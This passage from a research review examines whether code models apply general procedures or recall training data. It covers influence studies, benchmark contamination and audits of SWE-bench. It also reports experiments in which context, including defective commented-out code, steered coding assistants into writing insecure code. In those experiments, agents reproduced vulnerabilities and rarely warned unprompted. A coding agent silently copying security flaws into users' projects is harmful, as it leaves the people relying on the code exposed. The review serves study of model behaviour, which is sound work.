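Here $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log of the probability the model gives its answer, and $\nabla$ means the rate of change with respect to each of the network's weights. $H$ describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move, and $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x)$ estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ gives the effect of that shift on $f$. A high score means that counting the document for more would make the answer more probable.

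The researchers scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from throughout pretraining, against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved simple problems such as two-step arithmetic, like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations. The researchers used only problem types that the model got right at least 80% of the time.

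| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that gave the result of an individual step, but these ranked outside the top 500 for influence. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. This was mostly untrue of factual questions and of control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

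Much of the influential material was code. One high-scoring document for the slope questions was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data overall. A method the model learned from JavaScript apparently helped it with a question in English, a kind of transfer that general procedures should make possible.

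The study covers only a sample of the training data, which may leave out the documents that mattered most. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and they are probably right. The estimates also leave out fine-tuning and use only some of each network's weights. The study is good evidence that models apply known methods to new numbers, but it included no unfamiliar kind of problem, since finding a slope is a standard school exercise. Ruis and colleagues themselves write that models can still retrieve answers that occur often enough in their training data.

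*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a network on sequences generated by simple algorithms makes it better at algorithmic reasoning afterwards, and that the skills that improve vary with the kind of sequence. This supports the idea that procedures can carry over from one task to another, though how far they carry over depends on which procedures the data taught.

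### Problems with no published answer

More recent models give much stronger evidence against recall. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) contains 50 well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers had not been published. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. A model that had obtained the answer sheet would have reproduced those mistakes.

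In October 2026 OpenAI also released a computer-checked AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to even approximately solve many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Recall alone can't explain either result, because there was no answer to recall. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, in which a model recombines pieces of what it has learned, is harder to rule out. But if recombination can produce correct research calculations 49 times out of 50, it amounts to much of what people usually mean by applying a procedure.

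Neither result shows whether success is still more likely on familiar forms. An unpublished calculation can use standard notation and textbook methods, so the problem may be new even though its text resembles the training data. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same calculations in both standard and invented notation. The calculations would have to be harder than the ones already used, because a model that fails only once in 50 attempts leaves almost no room for a difference to appear. The proof is a single success, so it is weak evidence of how often models fail on similar conjectures. GPT-6 Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning, so its score isn't evidence about next-token prediction alone.

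### OpenAI's loss record

The losses that Pachocki published come from models before post-training, so they reflect prediction alone. Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, report a fit of two straight lines to these losses over time. On OpenAI's held-out code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would suggest a slowdown.

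Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 0.156 is larger than it looks. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 37% to 47%. Over a function of 100 tokens, it makes the text that a programmer wrote about ten billion times more probable. In the same period, models got better at predicting unseen code and solved previously unsolved problems, as one would expect if compression produces general abilities. Kaplan also says that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

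Several people doubt that a change in how models learn explains much of the acceleration. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

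A more basic difficulty is that a model's loss on code also depends on how much similar code it trained on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They used benchmark scores because they considered loss on a fixed dataset an invalid way to compare models trained on different data. OpenAI's record is that kind of comparison. If the company trained its later models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss would have fallen even if the rules they learned were no more general. Raschka lists working out how much code to include in the training mix as a likely source of future gains.

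OpenAI's code is probably not very far out of distribution either. The internal function names and project structure are unfamiliar, but most of the code is presumably in popular languages, uses public libraries and follows common conventions.

A sharper test would measure the same 13 models' loss on a rare language such as Gleam. If the gains come from general procedures, loss on Gleam should fall at roughly the same rate as loss on OpenAI's code. If the models are mainly fitting familiar code more closely, the gap between the two losses should widen.

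### When an altered task tests something else

Tests that make a familiar task unfamiliar, like the disguised planning puzzles, are the main evidence against the view that models learn general procedures. Defenders of that view reply that the change may have added a separate difficulty, which may be what the model fails at. The most fully developed example of this reply comes from a dispute about letter puzzles.

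Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problem, including some they designed from scratch so that nothing similar would be on the internet. On one new task, with patterns of digits in a grid, GPT-3 beat the human participants. Hodel and West, and later Lewis and Mitchell, responded with analogies in a shuffled alphabet. For example, in an alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n", because the last letter moves one place forward. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these puzzles than with the normal alphabet, and the critics concluded that the models' success depended on similarity to their training data.

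Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on 600 of these puzzles, but the accuracy of a version that could write and run code, tested on 120, was not significantly different from people's. Without being told to, this version used code to look up the positions of letters. It used code for nothing else, so it still had to find the rule itself. Of its errors, 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell found for people.

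The comparison is flawed, though, because the version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length and usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from working step by step. This doesn't help the critics much, since either way GPT-4 could solve the analogies and the original test didn't show it.

But the reply also partly supports their view. GPT-4 didn't need to count in the normal alphabet, because it already knew that l comes after k. Without that familiar sequence, it needed a tool. Something similar may happen in Brainfuck, where a programmer has to count memory cells and plus signs exactly. A model could understand a task perfectly and still lose count, but an agent allowed to write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code may avoid the problem.

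A defender could blame almost any failure on a separate weakness, so this reply is convincing only when someone identifies and tests that weakness, as Webb and colleagues did. The reply fails for McCoy and colleagues' ciphers, because GPT-4 did far worse with a shift of two places than with a shift of three, although the shorter shift takes no more counting.

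## The case that the surrounding context steers what the model writes

A code model's training data includes well-tested libraries, abandoned student projects and forum posts asking why a program doesn't work. People who emphasise context think a model uses its prompt to infer which of these kinds of text it is continuing, then carries on in the same way. On this view, which part of the training data an input resembles matters more than how closely it resembles the data as a whole. A prompt that looks like the start of a carefully written library should lead to better code than one that looks like a failed homework attempt, even if both ask for the same function and are equally common in the training data.

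### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The most precise version of this idea began as an explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. If $\theta$ stands for a concept and $y$ for the output, then

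$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the prediction the model would make if it were given the concept, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. Each example in the prompt changes the second factor. If the examples are on average half as probable under a rival concept as under the right one, ten of them cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000. The model then predicts almost as if it had been given the right concept.

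The prompt about Einstein is unusual text, because biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, in their setting, in-context learning still works with enough examples if the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the confusion from such jumps. So a prompt can work even when its text is unlike the training data, as long as the concept behind it occurs in that data.

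The proof makes the strong assumptions that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the documents come from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state produces each token and depends only on the state before it. Real code is more complicated, since a closing bracket can match one opened hundreds of lines earlier.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. If real models worked this way, a model could use context to select among things it had already learned, but not to learn anything new. However, the 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes later work in which models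 behaved like Bayesian predictors and handled classes of functions that did not occur in pretraining. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could do this by learning syntax and meaning separately and recombining them.

Their own results show that the theory is incomplete. It derives in-context learning from the training distribution alone, so networks that fit that distribution equally well should learn equally well from examples. Yet a 16-layer Transformer, the design behind current language models, reached 85% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 96% despite a slightly worse fit (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33). Reordering the same four examples also changed a Transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

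### Careful and careless authors

The same reasoning applies to the quality of code. Suppose that careful authors wrote 70% of the training code and that 5% of their functions contain a bug. Careless authors wrote the other 30%, and 30% of their functions contain one. Without further information, a model should expect a bug in the next function with probability $0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.125$. If the context already contains one function with a bug, Bayes' rule gives

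$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{bug}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.30}{0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05} = 0.72$$

The expected bug rate for the next function is then $0.72 \times 0.30 + 0.28 \times 0.05 = 0.23$, nearly twice as high as before.

| Code visible in the context | Chance of a careless author | Chance of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| One function without a bug | 0.24 | 0.11 |
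| One function with a bug | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Two functions with bugs | 0.94 | 0.28 |

A buggy function is much stronger evidence than a clean one. With these numbers, it takes six clean functions to cancel the effect of a single buggy function.

Bugs tend to occur together in the training data, so in pretraining, a model that always wrote correct code after a buggy function would have a higher loss than one that sometimes added another bug. A file full of common mistakes may also be closer to the training data than an unusually careful one, so input that resembles the training data can make a model's code worse. Reinforcement learning should weaken this effect, because whether code passes a test doesn't depend on who seems to have written it.

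### Buggy prompts in older models

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported an effect of this kind in Codex, an OpenAI GPT model with further training on code from GitHub. They predicted that such a model would complete confused code with more confused code and insecure code with more insecure code, even if it was capable of better. When they compared prompts containing good code with prompts containing subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code after the bugs, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little.

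*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies this result as unwanted imitation. It also reports that larger models wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts, so only the gap between clean and buggy prompts got worse. Imitation fits the growing gap better than another possible explanation Chen and colleagues discuss, that buggy prompts are out-of-distribution and so make the model perform worse. Subtle bugs are common on GitHub, and one would expect them to affect a larger model less. A larger model should also be better at detecting signs of a careless author, and so more likely to imitate one.

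A later experiment is not evidence of the same thing, though it is easy to mistake for it. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the first part of a program and had them write the rest. One set had 1,896 prompts based on HumanEval, each with one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus. A second set used real mistakes from programming contests. The table gives the range of pass@1 across four models.

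| | Correct beginning | Beginning with a bug | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed operators | 41–55% | 0.5–3% | 4–9% |
| Real contest mistakes | 24–38% | 1–4% | 3–9% |

The models would have done better with no code to continue. Part of the drop comes from the test's design, because the models had to work around the bug without editing the code they were given. More importantly, Dinh and colleagues read the failures of their best model and found that in 90% of them it ignored the bug and wrote its usual completion. This fits better with the view that models retrieve common text than with the view that they infer a careless author, since a model that did so would have added mistakes of its own.

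*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) is similarly ambiguous. It tested seven models, up to GPT-4o, on completing code where programmers had once made mistakes, and 44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones. The surrounding code may have led the models to repeat these bugs, or the models may have memorised the faulty versions from public repositories.

### Outdated calls and defective comments

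Library developers mark old functions as deprecated to tell programmers to stop using them. In PyTorch, a machine learning library, `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 such pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. On GitHub they found 9,022 functions that called an old one and 19,103 that called a new one. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models, up to GPT-3.5, write the next line.

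When a model used either a deprecated call or its replacement, it chose the deprecated call 70–90% of the time in functions that had originally used it, but only 9–18% of the time in functions that had originally used the replacement. The models apparently used other clues in the code, such as the names of variables and other functions, to infer when it was written. This is a large effect of context, though the models may have trained on some of these functions and remembered the missing line. Following the context isn't always a mistake, because a project that depends on an old version of a library may need the old call.

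Code that never runs can still affect what a model writes. Programmers often disable lines by turning them into comments, which the computer skips but a model still receives. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. They then removed the defective lines from 1,000 files with a known defect, such as an encrypted connection that allows outdated protocols. Two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, had to replace the missing lines using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

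When the researchers removed the defective lines and put nothing in their place, the coding assistants recreated the defect in 394 to 589 files, depending on the assistant and model. When the researchers put the lines back nearby as a comment, that number rose by 21–25% on average and by 58% in the worst case. Harmless commented-out code of the same length led to fewer defects than defective commented-out code. Labelling the defective comment as vulnerable didn't remove the effect, and telling the assistants to ignore commented-out code reduced the number of defects by at most 22%.

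The assistants weren't only copying, since the effect persisted when the researchers deleted the second half of the comment. But the comment was an earlier version of the exact lines the assistants had to write, so they would naturally use it. This is evidence that models reuse a nearby draft along with its flaws, but it is little evidence about whether they infer that an author is careless.

### Flaws that current coding agents copy

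The best evidence on recent models comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 20 known memory errors, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, from five open-source C and C++ projects. They removed the code around each error and asked coding agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Each task had two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. The researchers then tested the agents' code with an input known to trigger the original error.

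All five agents produced secure solutions much less often when the surrounding code was insecure, with the share falling by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The agents included ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so extensive post-training has not removed the influence of nearby code. Instructions changed the size of the drop but did not eliminate it.

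| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure projects, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 |
| Don't copy bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 |

These gaps were measured on a selected kind of task. Sun and colleagues chose errors that had similar code elsewhere in the project, and the agents needed the surrounding code to do the work. A solution passed if it compiled and survived the input that triggered the error, so the test measured security but not whether the code did its job. In a separate set of 96 tasks, three agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need to read. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it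 by 4.4.

The web applications also provide a direct test of the careless-author idea. If an agent treated any security flaw as a sign of a careless author, neighbours with one kind of flaw should lead it to introduce other kinds. Sun and colleagues gave agents neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application, and told them to follow the existing style. The effect on security was small and inconsistent, so the agents seem to use similar code as a template rather than as evidence of the author's general competence.

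A Bayesian could reply that the hidden concept is narrower, such as "a project that leaves out this particular check". That fits the results, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can propose a suitable concept for almost any pattern of copying. Alternatively, developers want agents that respect a project's conventions, and post-training for this may have made agents follow bad conventions as well as good ones.

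The agents' answers to follow-up questions are consistent with that explanation. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the specific error in 70% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they said in 77% of cases that they had followed a similarly flawed part of the project. Such explanations may not describe the real cause, but here the paired projects show independently that the nearby code caused the difference in results. The agents rarely gave a warning without being asked; Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 12% of its insecure solutions and GPT-6 Astra for none.

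Context may even have influenced GLM 5.3 more than its memory of the original code did. The projects are public, and in 64% of its attempts the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the original code, although nobody checked whether it remembered correctly. It still wrote less secure code when the nearby examples were insecure.

Two other studies of recent models had mixed results. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), models including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 adapted existing code to a new setting in which part of it was wrong, and they copied the faulty part unchanged in nearly 60% of cases. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding tools, showed six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 short functions, then had them write new code. Seeing the vulnerable version increased vulnerabilities by 1.0–5.5%, which was not a significant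 effect, and instructions to imitate the example made no clear difference.

That experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Sun and colleagues found for web applications. The models wrote vulnerable code about 45% of the time anyway, and with 200 functions per group, a difference has to reach about ten percentage points to be statistically significant. The result still suggests that a single isolated example has less influence than similar code in a project that the agent has to work with.

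### Prompt perplexity as a predictor

If models write best when their input resembles the training data, prompts with lower perplexity should give better results. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen and colleagues (2022) found that among different prompts for the same language task, those with lower perplexity tended to work better.

Improbable tokens can help locate bugs in code. Dinh and colleagues looked for the token whose probability fell furthest below that of the model's top choice, and treated its line as the most likely to contain a bug. A second model then rewrote that line before the first continued the program. For the best model in the main comparison, this raised pass@1 from 3% to 25% when the bug was a reversed operator, but only from 4% to 7% with real contest mistakes. A reversed operator often makes a line look strange, whereas a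 real programmer's mistake can look much like ordinary code. When there was no bug, the method lowered the score from 55% to 50%.

Perplexity is a poor guide to the flaws that Sun and colleagues studied. Removing a few safety checks from a large project hardly changes its perplexity, but it made the code the agents wrote far less secure. A model's confidence in its output isn't a reliable warning either. *Coding in a Bubble?* found that models assigned an average probability of 98% to the tokens of the bugs they copied.

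### System prompts and tone

Developers usually place a system prompt before the user's request, with general instructions on how the model should behave. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, compared five of them for writing Python and Java. The shortest told the model that it was a highly skilled code generator and described the task. Each of the others added a rule to the one before:

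- keep to the given function signature
- handle invalid inputs
- reason step by step in private
- cover enough edge cases to pass all possible tests

The researchers tested four open models, from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 360 combinations of settings. Adding rules did not steadily improve the code, and whether a rule helped or hurt depended on the model and the other settings. A rule can conflict with a task, for example by making a program raise an error for invalid input when the tests expect an empty list. The system prompt affected Java code more than Python code. Models may need less guidance in Python because they have trained on so much of it, but Java's stricter language rules could also explain the difference.

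Solved examples in the prompt sometimes lowered the scores of the larger code-specialised models. Xie and colleagues saw a similar drop in some of their artificial tests and suggested that the unfamiliar format of a list of examples can interfere with a model's predictions at first. A later section covers examples retrieved to help with unfamiliar code.

A short instruction can have a large effect when it addresses a specific weakness. Sun and colleagues added one sentence asking agents to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions rose from 42% to 68% in the insecure projects and from 91% to 100% in the secure ones. The model was evidently able to write the safer code but didn't always do so without being asked, which is consistent with context affecting which abilities a model uses.

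The emotional tone of a request can also affect the code, even when the task is the same. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the HumanEval tasks to sound like programmers with different personalities and levels of experience, in eight emotional states such as focused, tired or frustrated. They tested the resulting 14,760 versions on 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The effects differed between models, so no single tone worked best. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was more stable across phrasings than larger ones.

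Ma and colleagues conclude that a model's stability is largely separate from its performance, but their evidence is thin. Across the 14 models, those that performed better tended to be less stable (a correlation of −0.43). With so few models, this could be due to chance or reflect a real trade-off. High stability can also be misleading, because a model that fails a task however the user phrases it counts as perfectly stable on that task.

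## How much measured coding skill is recall of problems already seen

A model that has trained on a test problem may pass it by remembering the solution, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new work. Let $e$ be the share of a benchmark's problems that occurred in training, $a_1$ the model's accuracy on them, and $a_0$ the accuracy the same model would have had without that exposure. The score is then too high by

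$$\text{inflation} = e\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

If a model has trained on every problem in a benchmark and solves 80% of them, but would have solved 78% anyway, its score is inflated by 2 percentage points. If it has trained on only a fifth of the problems but solves 95% of those instead of 45%, its score is inflated by 10 points. Researchers can often show that $e$, the share of problems the model has trained on, is above zero. It is much harder to estimate $a_0$, the model's accuracy on those problems had it not trained on them, because nobody trained that version of the model.

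### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence of recall concerns the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The audit gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, then 15 turns to draw out what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized. GPT-5 could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, another model judged how much task-specific information had come out. In the strongest cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the solution. All three models reproduced a reference fix or exact details of a problem description for at least some tasks.

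Some published examples are stronger evidence of recall than others. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix, including line numbers, for a bug in Django, a popular web framework. This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the task or a copy of it.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the comment above them. The reference fix deletes those lines, and a model taking the real test can read them in the repository. The quotation shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but it doesn't show whether Claude had trained on the fix.

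Given a task ID and part of a sentence, GPT-5.2 produced the new condition from another Django fix. It put the condition before the lines that look up a custom login field, while the reference fix puts it after them, so the output is not the exact reference fix, as OpenAI describes it. GPT-5.2's version would reject logins where a site passes, say, an email address instead of a username. A model can therefore remember a fix well enough to prove that it has seen it and still reproduce it incorrectly.

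OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task about pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

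Flawed tests like these make recall more valuable, because a model that remembers the required name has an advantage over a more skilled one that doesn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might know that too, so GPT-5.2 may have recalled the test problem or may have used ordinary knowledge of the library.

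OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of probing had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

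The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is higher than expected if these labels are right. Leaving aside the tasks with weak tests, the two reviews imply that 23–25% of the benchmark is unfair to a model that follows the description. A model that passed every other task would score 75–77%, so the leading model must have passed some tasks labeled unfair, making up at least 4–5% of the benchmark. It may have remembered them or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have labeled some fair tasks as unfair.

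### What exposure to a problem is worth

OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much recall inflates scores. It doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so even $e$ is unknown. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw them out of each model, whereas nobody prompts a model to remember anything in the normal test. Many of the fixes are also easy enough that recall may add nothing to the score. For example, a current model could probably work out that a login function should stop early when there is no username.

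If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 of the almost impossible tasks only through recall, recall inflated its score by 6.2 points. This estimate is rough. It is too high if some of those passes were good guesses, as is probable, and too low if recall also helped on ordinary tasks, as it may have.

Another sign of familiarity is how well models can name the file that contains a bug from the problem report alone. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites accuracy of up to 76% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other repositories. Models can reach 53% by sensible guessing, since a report about login errors suggests a file with a name like `auth.py`. The higher accuracy on SWE-bench Verified could come from memory of the test problems or from general familiarity with a few famous projects. Researchers test models on disguised repositories to try to separate these two explanations.

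Measuring recall directly requires two versions of a model, one trained on the test problems and one not. The Hubble suite includes such pairs for multiple-choice questions. Its developers inserted test questions and their answers into the pretraining data of one model, then trained a second model on the same data without them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed the results for models with 8 billion parameters.

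| Copies of a question in the training data | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 21 |
| 64 | 38 |
| 256 | 40 |

A single copy of a test question in the training data raised scores very little, but 16 copies raised them a great deal. The figures for code would differ because programs are longer than multiple-choice answers, but the pattern suggests that the number of copies of each problem matters, not just the number of problems exposed. Recall should therefore raise scores on popular exercises far more than on a bug fix that appears once in a project's history.

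### Semantic duplicates

Copies of a popular exercise are rarely identical. A training item that is worded differently from a test problem but still teaches its solution is a semantic duplicate. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3.

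The researchers used all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used another model to turn every passage and every test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took the 0.1% of passages with the closest embeddings and selected 100 from each of five datasets. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each passage contained the same task, a more general one, or the key idea. For an MBPP exercise on flattening a nested list, one match was another function that flattens nested lists, written differently.

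Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The MBPP result is solid because about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates. The Codeforces figure depends more on the judge, which wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. If it wrongly accepted even 1%, and its errors were independent, 63% of problems would get at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce these errors. They regard their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed many true duplicates and they searched very little of the pretraining data.

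It is also debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that any working programmer has seen. A benchmark of such exercises mostly measures whether a model has learned common Python, and removing all duplicates of them from the training set would remove much of what beginners are taught.

Developers try to remove test problems from their training data, mostly by looking for long stretches of matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published methods on the duplicates they had found. The best one removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. Together, they removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

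The researchers split MBPP in half to find out how much duplicates help. They trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. They also tested it on HumanEval to see whether any gain extended to a related benchmark.

| Further training on | Half with duplicates | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
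| Nothing | 46.4% (both halves) | 46.4% (both halves) | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar passages that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on exact copies of test problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on those problems and by only 2.4 on the rest, which looks like memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively, so most of the benefit carried over to problems without duplicates. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be chance.

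Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to other problems in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. By that definition, their result for code isn't shallow, because HumanEval scores rose more than MBPP scores. The duplicates may have been good practice in writing short Python functions. The evidence for shallow generalisation comes mainly from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Both exact and semantic duplicates added about 20 points on both halves, while scores on a related set of detective stories stayed flat. But the detective stories were a poor test of transfer, because Olmo 3 scored only slightly above chance on them to begin with.

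The researchers also estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They added duplicates of half of MuSR to ordinary post-training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data in all three models. This is a large effect for a plausible rate of duplication. However, the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data, so the result only estimates how much duplicates could raise accuracy on a benchmark.

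The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether accuracy follows closeness to the training data. Passages with very similar embeddings that didn't teach the same task gave no clear gain on MBPP or MuSR, and they lowered accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 36.9% to 22.9%. This counts against the simple view that closeness in topic and wording is enough to raise accuracy. But the comparison is not quite fair. The similar passages came from data Olmo 3 had already trained on, so it could learn little from seeing them again, while the duplicates were new and had solutions from a much stronger model. A comparison using new passages of both kinds, with solutions of equal quality, would be more convincing.

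### Memorisation advantage

Searching for duplicates works only when the training data is public. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in the models' behaviour instead. They expect a memorised answer to depend on the exact wording of the question, so accuracy should drop suddenly once the wording changes enough, whereas it should fall gradually if the model has learned a general method.

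They made five increasingly altered versions of each input, by paraphrasing descriptions or giving variables random names, and collected three answers to each version. If $m_k$ is the average quality of the answers at level $k$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k\,(m_k - m_{k+1})$$

Suppose quality goes from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.80, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25 as the changes increase. The sensitivity is the largest single drop, 0.50. If quality instead falls by 0.12 at every step, from 0.90 to 0.30, the total loss is almost the same but the sensitivity is only 0.12.

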